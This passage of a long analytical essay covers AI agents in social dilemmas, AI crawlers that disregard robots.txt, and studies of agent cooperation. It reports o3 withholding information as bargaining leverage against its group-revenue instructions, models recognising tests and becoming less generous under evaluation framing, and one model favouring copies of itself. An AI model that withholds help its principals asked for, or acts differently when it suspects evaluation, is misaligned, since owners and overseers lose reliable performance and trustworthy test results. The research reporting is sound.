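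A better explanation is that few people make the choice at all. TCP's rules come with the operating system, and most computer owners do not know they exist. Households also receive much more data than they send, so the relevant settings are usually on a company's server. Its engineers can change them easily, and some have good reason to.

The defaults have also become more aggressive. In 2006, Linux adopted CUBIC, which cuts the sending rate by 30% after a loss instead of by half, and Windows and Apple's systems later did the same. Google went further in 2016 with BBR, which it used for YouTube. The first version largely ignored losses and estimated the link's capacity directly. Ranysha Ware and colleagues reported in 2019 that a single BBR connection competing with 16 standard ones took about 40% of a link, when an equal share would have been about 6%.

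Google said it wanted to avoid the delays that standard TCP causes by filling routers' queues, and it made later versions of its software respond more to losses. But unlike almost all households, Google had the expertise to change its software and enough traffic to make the effort worthwhile.

### AI crawlers and robots.txt

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors may read. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the convention dates from 1994 and became a formal standard in 2022, but it provides no enforcement. The shared resource is the sites' capacity to serve pages and, in the longer run, their owners' willingness to keep pages open. An AI company can get more data by ignoring the file.

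Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy university website. They started with a permissive file and then introduced three stricter versions, for two weeks each. These are the average compliance rates, weighted by the number of visits:

| Rule | All bots | AI assistants | AI training-data crawlers | AI search crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
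| Wait 30 seconds between pages | 62% | 91% | 56% | 90% |
| Read only one section | 31% | 13% | 35% | 67% |
| Read nothing | 26% | 100% | 77% | 35% |

Some of this compliance was accidental, since many bots were waiting 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to. Some of the violations may also have come from impostors, because a bot can give any name.

Most of the best-known AI crawlers obeyed when the site banned them completely: OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot. ByteDance, which makes no promise to comply, runs Bytespider, which ignored the ban almost entirely. Apple's Applebot also ignored it almost entirely, although Apple promises to comply. However, Apple says in its documentation that Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler on sites that do not mention Applebot by name, and the university had exempted Google's crawler from the ban.

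Bots that ran a web browser without a screen, and usually did not identify their owners, complied with the ban 1% of the time. A company that puts its name on its crawler risks complaints, lawsuits and lost licensing deals if it breaks the rules, so compliance may be in its interest. But companies that intend to break the rules also have a reason to hide their names, so the comparison doesn't show that being identifiable makes a company more likely to comply.

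In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied AI search agents, a newer kind of visitor that fetches a page when a user asks a question. Anthropic's agent had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no requests for the file from OpenAI's agent, and none they could attribute to xAI's. The test sites allowed every bot, so neither agent broke a ban, but Chen and colleagues conclude that neither honours robots.txt.

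xAI's agent also sent a median of six requests per question, while the other two sent one. It presented itself as an ordinary browser and used addresses on more than a thousand networks. None of the services waited when a server asked them to try again later.

OpenAI says robots.txt "may not apply" to its agent because a person initiates each visit. The argument has some merit, since a person's browser does not consult the file either. Chen and colleagues reply that the agent passes the page to software instead of showing it to the user. Kim and colleagues found in an early 2025 experiment that the same agent obeyed the complete ban, and they listed OpenAI as promising to respect robots.txt. The company seems to have changed its policy since then, and a change like this affects every user's agent at once.

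### The load on websites

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia, the organisation that hosts Wikipedia, grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, largely because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, which implies that a bot's page view caused about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from a central data centre at greater expense.

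The crawlers' owners may not have set out to take more than their share. A Wikipedia editor who commented on the post pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so people who wanted the whole collection had no considerate way to get it. Mueller replied that crawlers were also scraping material that Wikimedia did offer in bulk. She thought companies probably preferred a tool that worked on every site to one made specially for Wikimedia. On her account, much of the damage comes from companies saving themselves some programming at Wikimedia's expense. Wikimedia sells access to its data, so it has a financial interest in where companies get it.

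The problem has continued. In October 2026, Wikimedia said that OpenAI's agents may have contributed to disruptions on its sites earlier that year (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

The evidence about small sites comes mostly from their owners' accounts. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes open-source projects struggling under aggressive crawlers. *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable* reports that OpenAI's crawlers visited Triplegangers, which sells 3D models, so many times that its online shop went down.

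### Blocking and charging

Many site owners responded by closing their pages to AI crawlers. *terms.txt* reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text restricted by robots.txt in several large training collections rose from almost nothing to more than 5%. For the most actively maintained sites, the share was more than a quarter. By 2025, 9.5% of the sites studied in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) barred the crawler of Common Crawl, whose public collections many AI developers use.

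A ban in robots.txt keeps out only the crawlers that obey it. Companies that ignore the file can still read pages that competitors who obey it can't, so site owners who rely on it give an advantage to the companies they most want to exclude.

Technical barriers avoid this problem but have others. Kim and colleagues note that puzzles meant to keep out bots annoy human visitors, and that AI can now solve them easily. Owners can block a bot's internet addresses, but it can move to new ones. When Chen and colleagues checked 100 of xAI's requests, only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking the addresses behind the other 62 might also shut out ordinary readers. Some owners set "tarpits", which lead crawlers through endless fake pages.

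Others want payment. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* are among the newspapers that banned other popular AI crawlers but admitted OpenAI's because of licensing agreements. A small site can rarely negotiate such an agreement, but it could charge crawlers for each visit. Like the fee for aggressive bookings, this charge would make them pay for some of the load they cause.

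Chen and colleagues identify a weakness in charging per visit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others. If a site charges one cent per visit and the AI company uses its copy to answer a hundred questions, the site earns a hundredth of a cent per answer. Reuse reduces the load on the site, so the charge may still cover the cost of serving the page. But charging per visit is a poor way to pay for the writing, because the publisher cannot see how many answers the company produced from each copy.

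Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reports that visits prompted by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold on its network during 2025. It also sells tools for detecting and blocking bots, so it benefits when site owners worry about bots. Not all owners do, since in Cloudflare's data GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often explicitly allow, as well as the one they most often ban by name.

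### What defaults do to the prediction

Changing the software can take more effort than the gain is worth to its owner. Suppose the booking assistants are restrained by default, and making one aggressive takes effort that its owner counts as a loss of 5. Each aggressive booking gains 0.8, so if nobody retaliates, the change is worthwhile only for owners who expect to make at least seven bookings, and occasional diners will keep the default.

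A default is weak protection if people can easily get around it. Napster, another early file-sharing service, automatically shared whatever its users downloaded, but they could move the files to another folder and often did. BitTorrent users had to hear about BitTyrant, trust it and install it before they could stop uploading more than necessary to their partners. Few did, despite a 70% gain in speed, perhaps because many left downloads running while they did something else.

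For a large company, changing the software takes little effort compared with the gain. An engineer at Google or OpenAI can change how a program treats millions of other people's connections or pages. The company's size can encourage restraint if the harm falls on its own users, as it would have for Azureus. Website owners are less protected because they are often not the AI company's customers.

Personal assistants could make it much easier for everyone else to depart from the default. An owner can ask for aggressive bookings in a sentence, without finding or installing a new program, and only the developer's restrictions or the assistant's training would prevent it from complying. BitTorrent's users left their software unchanged when changing it took more effort than that, so their behavior is weak evidence that owners of AI assistants will do the same.

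## Do AI agents built on language models behave as the argument predicts?

An owner who wants an AI assistant to book aggressively can simply tell it to, so whether the prediction about open systems holds depends on the goals owners set and how faithfully assistants pursue them. Researchers know far more about the assistants than about the owners, because in most experiments the researchers set the goals themselves.

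### Models told to maximise their own points

In CoopEval, published in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues put language models into four social dilemmas and told each one to maximise its own points. They tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

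Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player version of the booking problem. In the third, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Each player therefore gains by undercutting the other, until both name $2.

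In single-round games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the three-player one. The average score was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. GPT-4o scored −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, because the other models usually defected when it cooperated.

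The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned trust or the welfare of the group. Given a selfish goal and a single round, the models behaved as the theory predicts self-interested agents will.

### What the mechanisms changed

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms to the games. With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done recently. In a fuller version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. With mediation and contracts, the models made the proposals and voted on which to use.

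Their theorem about contracts and mediators also covers repetition and the fuller reputation scheme, if another round is likely enough. In these games, cooperation by everyone is an equilibrium under each of the four, but so is defection by everyone. The theory is therefore compatible with a score of 1 or of 0, and the models landed in between:

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
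|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Self-interest can account for much of the cooperation when the game is repeated. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Defecting against a partner who uses grim trigger gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so a self-interested agent has reason to cooperate if the chance of another round is at least one half. The experiments used chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all above that threshold, and the models cooperated about equally often at each.

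The models' behaviour under the reputation schemes is harder to explain. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although a good record is then less useful. An agent that correctly calculated its own advantage would have done neither. Giving the models more information about past partners seems to have made their decisions worse, since the fuller scheme scored lower than the simpler one.

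Contracts produced the highest total payoff, but the players did not share it equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. A contract moves payoffs between players, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting, so an owner it represented might reasonably have objected to the terms.

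### Selection can spread cooperation or destroy it

Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more than average became more common and the rest became rarer (last column of the table). Without a mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o and with it most of the remaining cooperation. Selection brought cooperation close to the maximum when the mechanism was repetition, mediation or contracts.

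A simplified version of their prisoner's dilemma shows how the same process can have opposite effects. Let *x* be the share of the population that cooperates. In a single round with a random partner, a cooperator gets 2*x* on average and a defector gets 3*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*. The defector earns 1 more whatever the value of *x*, so defection spreads.

Now suppose that pairs play repeatedly, with a 0.8 chance of another round, and that the cooperators use tit-for-tat. A pair plays five rounds on average, which gives these expected totals:

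| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

Tit-for-tat now averages 4 + 6*x* and defection 5 + 2*x*, so tit-for-tat earns more and selection spreads cooperation if *x* is above one quarter. Below that share, selection spreads defection. CoopEval's populations began with equal shares of all six models, most of which could cooperate when cooperating earned them more. The same mechanisms might increase cooperation much less in a population where nearly all members defected at the start.

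### Users who copy one another

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies selection in much larger groups. Its opening example, in which many users' assistants share one online service, closely resembles the booking problem, and one of its three games has exactly the same payoffs as that problem.

In the second game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes to preventing a disaster, and anyone who does not contribute gets 1 extra either way. In the third, which resembles the fishery, players harvest a resource that regrows, but nothing is left if they all harvest intensively in the first round.

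Willis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. These are small, cheap models, and at least the last two have newer successors. Each model had to describe a strategy and then turn the description into a program, rather than choose a move in every round. The instructions asked for either a selfish strategy or a collective one, using words such as "opportunistic" or "altruistic". Each program then played 20 rounds, and its only input was the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

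The models followed these instructions to different degrees. Willis and colleagues tested the programs against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. In the game with the booking payoffs, the selfish programs cooperated between 8% and 14% of the time. Claude's collective programs cooperated 68% of the time and GPT's 67%, but Gemini's only 39%. An owner who asks for a considerate assistant may therefore get different behaviour from different companies' models.

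Willis and colleagues next simulated 512 users who could copy one another. A user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to adopt the other's model and type of instruction if the other had earned more. After 2,000 generations, welfare had settled at these percentages of the range between the worst and best possible totals:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
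|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking payoffs | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

With the booking payoffs, these figures give users an average of 1.65 per round in groups of 4 and 1.04 in groups of 64. If every agent had been aggressive, users would have averaged 1.

The 23% in the disaster game is no better than the score a group would get if nobody contributed. The total is lowest when the group falls one contributor short and the contributions are wasted. In a group of 64, 31 contributors then end up with nothing and 33 free riders have 1 each, for a total of 33. The best possible total is 160. If nobody contributes, the total is 64, which gives a score of (64 − 33)/(160 − 33), or about 24%.

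Small groups did better partly because they differed more from one another. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of collective users, who then do well together and attract imitators. A random group of 64 would almost never be entirely collective. Under the booking payoffs, aggression is also less tempting in a small group.

The results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners, but larger groups were at greater risk throughout. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching, and assumed that users tell one another roughly how well they are doing. Real diners seldom do, which would slow imitation. Willis and colleagues present the results as showing where imitation leads and do not predict how long it would take.

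### A partial conflict from October 2026

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports more complicated results for newer models. The study tested Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, everyone risks losing whatever they have kept.

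Players in the same game share the same pool and risk, so whoever contributes least does best within the group. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to stop contributing in the last round. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random.

In a population of 30 agents in randomly mixed groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Gemini almost always contributed exactly its share. An agent that makes its own group fail still does better than its partners, but in a larger population, agents in successful groups can do better than that agent. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both populations.

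This is compatible with the results of Willis and colleagues, who varied the group size and kept the population at 512, whereas Huynh and colleagues varied the population and kept the groups at six. A large population can help cooperation by giving users successful groups to copy, while large groups hurt it because each member gets back less of what it contributes. A popular booking service would have both, so Willis and colleagues' groups of 64 seem the closer comparison.

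### A barter market that kept working

The market that Ng and Shen (2026) simulated in July 2026 did not collapse, although *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* starts from roughly the idea that self-interested models cannot trade at all without a formal mechanism. *CoopEval*'s score of 0.07 might suggest the same idea.

Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3, an older model, each produced one of three goods and bartered for the other two. Each unit an agent produced reduced its utility by 1, and each unit it consumed of the other two goods added 3. An agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own. The agents were told that they had no obligation to cooperate and that their only goal was to maximise their own utility.

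From round 51, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated. By round 151, these programs made up 16 of the 34 traders. Agents that could only talk to one another still averaged 1,209 in utility over 200 rounds, or about 6 per round. An agent that never traded could have made at most 0. Average utility in the last 50 rounds was only 11% lower than in the first 50, when there were no cheats.

The likely reason is that this market already gave agents several incentives not to cheat. Each agent traded repeatedly with seven to nine neighbours and could see how often each had cheated it. Any agent could also broadcast a warning. Ng and Shen call this the "communication only" condition, but it also includes repeated trade and a simple form of reputation. A market where strangers traded only once would be a much harder test.

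Adding a mediator raised average utility to 1,556, but contracts lowered it slightly, to 1,130. Contracts had done best in CoopEval, where agents needed only one for a whole game, whereas agents in the market had to negotiate a new one for each trade. The market agents ignored or rejected many proposals and breached 21% of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty. They completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without them.

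Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the small gap between contracts and no mechanism could be due to chance. Another reason for caution is that the honest agents' utility rose from 1,556 to 1,773 when Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models told to sabotage the market. Ng and Shen think the clumsy saboteurs gave honest agents more partners to trade with. The strongest of their six attacks lowered utility by 13%.

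### Agents that pursue their goals badly

An agent can also fail to pursue its assigned goal, even when that goal is to help everyone. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model and gave each copy tasks that required pieces held by others. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender still had it afterwards. The instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue, so the best policy was to ask for missing pieces and send every piece requested.

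The eight models tested date from 2025, and all now have newer successors. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as the best policy. The others completed 65% (Claude Sonnet 4), 50% (o3-mini), 46% (DeepSeek-R1), 39% (GPT-5-mini), 31% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), 17% (o3) and 6% (GPT-4.1-mini). OpenAI's o3 did much worse than o3-mini, although o3 is the more capable model.

To test whether models were unwilling or unable to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it was capable of the task. It reached 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. In its private notes, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, and 39% of the notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage. The researchers found no such mentions in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude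 Sonnet 4.

The results for o3-mini are less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, yet its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests for it. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it, so poor results in this condition are not always a sign of unwillingness to cooperate.

Self-interest also explains o3's behaviour poorly. The model held out for something in return before sending information, as a trader might, although its instructions had asked for something else. Sending information did not reduce an agent's own revenue, and holding out left everyone waiting. A payment of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the optimum.

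Huynh and colleagues found the opposite failing: models contributed even when it helped nobody. When the risk of disaster was zero, every contribution was a pure loss, but four of the five models still put in between 18 and 37 of their 40 units. The original instructions never stated a goal, so contributing could have been a reasonable guess about what the researchers wanted. When the researchers then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude, Gemini and Qwen cut their contributions to less than 5 units at zero risk, but Grok 4.20 still gave about 37.

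Stating a goal did not make the models respond properly to the risk either. At a 10% risk, members of a group that contributes nothing keep an average of 36 units each, while members of a group that meets the target keep 20. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units each. Extreme caution could explain this, but not Grok's contributions when there was no risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

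### Shopping for a customer

A loyal agent can also fail at ordinary shopping. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the order met every requirement, the customer's utility was twice the order's usual price, minus what the agent paid. If it missed any requirement, the customer lost what the agent paid.

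Suppose the usual price is $11. An agent that finds the right dinner for $9 leaves its customer $13 better off, while one that pays $9 at a restaurant without music leaves its customer $9 worse off. Each agent was instructed to maximise this gain, or utility. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were automatically given the three most suitable businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves.

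Longer lists of businesses led to worse choices. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, and Bansal and colleagues report that this gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying fast as from offering better quality.

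These models are now old, and newer ones may search better. But the experiment shows why someone who knows the owner's utility accurately can still predict poorly what the agent will buy. A restaurant that knew about the bias toward first offers would spend its money on replying faster and might not improve its food.

### Bargaining for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the closest thing to a field test, a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office in which 69 employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. The agents then negotiated without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

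Anthropic also ran three trial versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's smallest and most capable models, respectively. Opus raised the price of the same item by an average of $2.68 when selling and lowered it by $2.45 when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

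This advantage doesn't increase total welfare, because a better price for one owner is a worse price for another. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Those deals may have created some value, but some of them might have left Haiku users worse off.

The owners hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Haiku's users would therefore have had little reason to stop using it, even though it was costing them money.

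Anthropic found that asking agents to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices, their chances of making a sale, or what buyers paid, after allowing for the asking prices sellers had named in their interviews. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold, but mainly because their asking prices were higher. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one played an exasperated cowboy down on his luck at its owner's request.

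This result does not apply to the booking example, because a seller who bargains too hard can lose the sale, while holding several restaurant tables always gains the owner 0.8. With only 69 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Anthropic notes some tension with research by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

### What owners ask for

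Project Deal is also the only one of these studies in which the owners chose the goals, and their choices differed. One told Claude that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler" and wanted to help colleagues with their hobbies. Another told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A third offered a day with her dog for free.

Owners who want to be nice fit the theory if their utility includes kindness, but they don't fit the assumption that each agent gives no weight to anyone else's interests. But these owners' circumstances encouraged kindness. They worked together, had each received $100 to spend, and would have to hand over the goods in person. An owner who will never meet the other owners has less to lose by being greedy.

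Owners probably make most requests, such as "a table for four at eight", without telling the assistant how much trouble it is allowed to cause other people. Its behaviour then depends on its training and on the developer's instructions, which the owner may never see.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) offers some evidence about such defaults in newer models. In October 2026, Perrault and Wilder tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a fictional environment where each model had to earn credits to pay for its own computing and had no goal set by an owner. Each model repeatedly chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another model.

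Claude Fable 5.1 acted as if a credit for almost any other model was worth as much as a credit for itself. It also accepted being shut down so that another model could continue. The main exception was a model said to spend its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to see shut down. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a copy of itself or a model with similar goals the same weight as itself, but gave other models less. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 were more generous when future partners would see their choices, which suggests that they were generous partly to improve their reputations.

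The wording of the task strongly affected the models' behaviour. When Perrault and Wilder told them that the task was an evaluation and that success meant a high average number of credits, Sol and GLM became much less generous, and Fable began to favour copies of itself. The same models could look considerate or self-interested depending on a few sentences that an owner or developer might write. Even if a model values other AI models by default, that is little evidence of how it would treat the human owners behind them when acting as an assistant.

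Models given an individual goal do not necessarily become destructive. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which generating text used up an agent's energy. The agents were five small open models from the Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen families. Some were told to maximise their own energy and others to maximise the group's. Those with the group goal donated energy to revive others, and sometimes shut down as a result. Those with the individual goal rarely used sabotage when it was available, although they sometimes gave one another self-serving advice. Sabotage also used up energy, so an agent maximising only its own supply often had little reason to use it.

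### How far do the games resemble deployment?

Most of these experiments differ from a working assistant's situation in ways that could shift the results in either direction. In the games, the models could see what every choice was worth to every player. An assistant that requests a table does not see that its request lowers the payoff of nine other people by 0.2 each. A considerate assistant could therefore cause harm without realising it, and a selfish one might miss opportunities that a list of payoffs would have made obvious.

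*CoopEval* also gave unusually blunt instructions. It told models to maximise their points, because game theory assumes that a player's payoffs already include everything the player cares about. Such an instruction is a good test of whether a model can pursue a selfish goal, but it leaves no room for the ordinary consideration for others that an owner might expect without asking for it. The users in Willis and colleagues' study were more like real users, since they gave only a general direction and left the model to interpret it.

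A model may also recognise a familiar game. Tewolde and colleagues' models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because its solution appears so often in training text. GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of Perrault and Wilder's ordinary trials, compared with 4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models may have recognised a test more often than these figures show, because they can do so without mentioning it and because the researchers saw only summaries of the two closed models' reasoning.

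Perrault and Wilder warn that results from one simulated setting may not predict behaviour in another. They expect future models to have more stable dispositions, because developers who want agents to work independently have a reason to train them that way. If they are right, agents' behaviour will depend more on developers' choices and less on the wording of a single request.

Project Deal avoids several of these problems because the goods and the owners were real. But selling a bicycle to a colleague is not a social dilemma, since both sides can gain from the sale and either can refuse. The experiments that did involve social dilemmas used simulated owners. None of the experiments tested a situation like the booking example, in which real owners' assistants compete for a shared service that they can collectively overload.

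## Should agents be built to give weight to other parties' welfare?

Developers could build agents that give some weight to everyone their actions affect, not just to their owners. Nicholas Jennings, an early advocate of this idea, later co-wrote the survey that recommends individual maximisation. His 1997 paper with Campos, *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents*, described agents that keep their autonomy but also take account of the society they belong to. Such an agent may take an action if the combined benefit to itself and the society outweighs the combined loss. Two years later, Kalenka and Jennings tested a principle of this kind on simulated agents unloading lorries at a warehouse.

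### Fire chiefs who share bulldozers

Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, turned the idea into a decision rule. For each available action, an agent calculates

*w*₁ × (its own utility) + *w*₂ × (the others' utility)

and picks the action with the highest result. The formula comes from Harsanyi's weighted sum, but here each agent applies its own weights and no planner is needed.

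They tested different weights in a simulated park. Six agents each fought fires in one region with one, two or three bulldozers, which they could lend to one another, and each agent's utility was higher the less land it lost. Selfish agents (weights of 1 and 0) asked for bulldozers but never lent any. Selfless agents (0 and 1) lent on request but never asked. Balanced agents (0.5 and 0.5) did both when the benefit was clear.

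When all six agents had the same weights, balanced agents saved the most land across the park. Selfish agents did badly when bulldozers were scarce, partly because they wasted time on requests that nobody would grant. Selfless agents did better than selfish ones but lost land that a loan could have saved. Hogg and Jennings were surprised that agents that put a weight of 0.75 on the others and 0.25 on themselves did very badly as individuals when bulldozers were scarce. These agents still asked for help, but their neighbours often could not spare it, and the fires spread in the meantime.

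Hogg and Jennings then replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the group with selfish agents. Selfless agents suffered more than balanced ones, which kept a bulldozer if they needed it themselves. A few selfish agents improved a selfless group, because they asked for bulldozers that had been sitting idle. Agents that adjusted their weights to the circumstances did better still, by almost 50% in some conditions.

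The park was a favourable place to test the idea because every agent's success was measured in the same unit, land, and no owner could replace a balanced agent with a selfish one. The agents had to estimate how each action would affect every neighbour. Hogg and Jennings considered this feasible for tens of agents but thought it would take too much computation for thousands.

### How much weight is enough?

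Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, use a single number, λ, for the weight. A prosocial agent maximises

*V* = own payoff + λ × total welfare.

The agent is self-interested if λ is 0, and only the total matters to it if λ is very large. In either case it can satisfy the axioms of utility theory, which do not require selfishness.

In the booking example, restraint costs an assistant's owner 0.8 and raises the total by 1, so it changes *V* by λ − 0.8. The assistant will therefore show restraint if λ is at least 0.8, whatever the other nine do. This requires less altruism than it may seem to, because the total includes the owner's own payoff, so *V* counts that payoff 1 + λ times and everyone else's λ times. At the threshold, a unit for a stranger counts 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, as much as a unit for the owner. With *n* assistants, the threshold is 1 − 2/*n*,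 which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

The threshold also depends on what the better table is worth to the owner. If it is worth *b* instead of 1, restraint costs the owner *b* − 0.2 and adds 2 − *b* to the total, so λ must be at least (*b* − 0.2)/(2 − *b*):

| Value of the better table (*b*) | λ needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 | 17 |

Above 2, aggression raises total welfare, and no weight will make the assistant hold back. A moderate λ therefore prevents the aggression that does the most harm for the least gain, without anyone collecting a fee. But the assistant has to know roughly how much its behaviour harms other people, which a real booking page would not show.

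Even a small weight can be useful. An assistant with a λ of 0.1 gives up one unit of its owner's payoff only if the total rises by at least ten, so it would still be aggressive in the booking example. But it would promptly cancel a table its owner no longer needed. Any weight above zero would also give an agent enough reason to help others when doing so doesn't reduce its own payoff, for example by sharing the information that o3 withheld from copies of itself.

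### Contracts that cannot tell situations apart

Good rules might seem to make prosocial agents unnecessary, since a fee of 0.8 or more already produces restraint. Huang and colleagues argue that rules alone will often fall short. Their argument draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which studies agreements that cannot cover every eventuality, and goes as follows:

1. The payoffs depend on the situation, and the agents may find themselves in any of several.
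2. A contract can distinguish some situations but not others. It has to apply the same rule to all those it cannot tell apart, even if the best actions differ.
3. In some of these situations, none of the outcomes with the highest total is a Nash equilibrium under the contract.
4. Self-interested agents then settle for less. The "cooperation gap" is the average difference between the highest possible total and the total in the agents' best equilibrium.

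The theorem is that this gap is above zero for every contract or other mechanism that fits the description. If no best outcome is an equilibrium, every equilibrium has a lower total than the best. This happens with positive probability, and the gap is at least zero in all other situations, so the average gap is positive.

The argument relies mostly on the assumption that the best outcome is sometimes not an equilibrium, which is nearly the conclusion itself. This assumption does not follow just from a contract's inability to tell situations apart. Suppose the better table is worth 1 to some owners and 3 to others, perhaps because they need wheelchair access, and the booking service cannot tell which is which. Aggression is harmful in the first case and beneficial in the second, so a ban and blanket permission would each be wrong in one case. A fee of 1.8, equal to the harm done to the other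 nine, works in both cases because only owners who value the table at 3 gain by paying it. The service does not need to know how much the table is worth to each owner, because the owner's assistant knows and can decide whether to pay.

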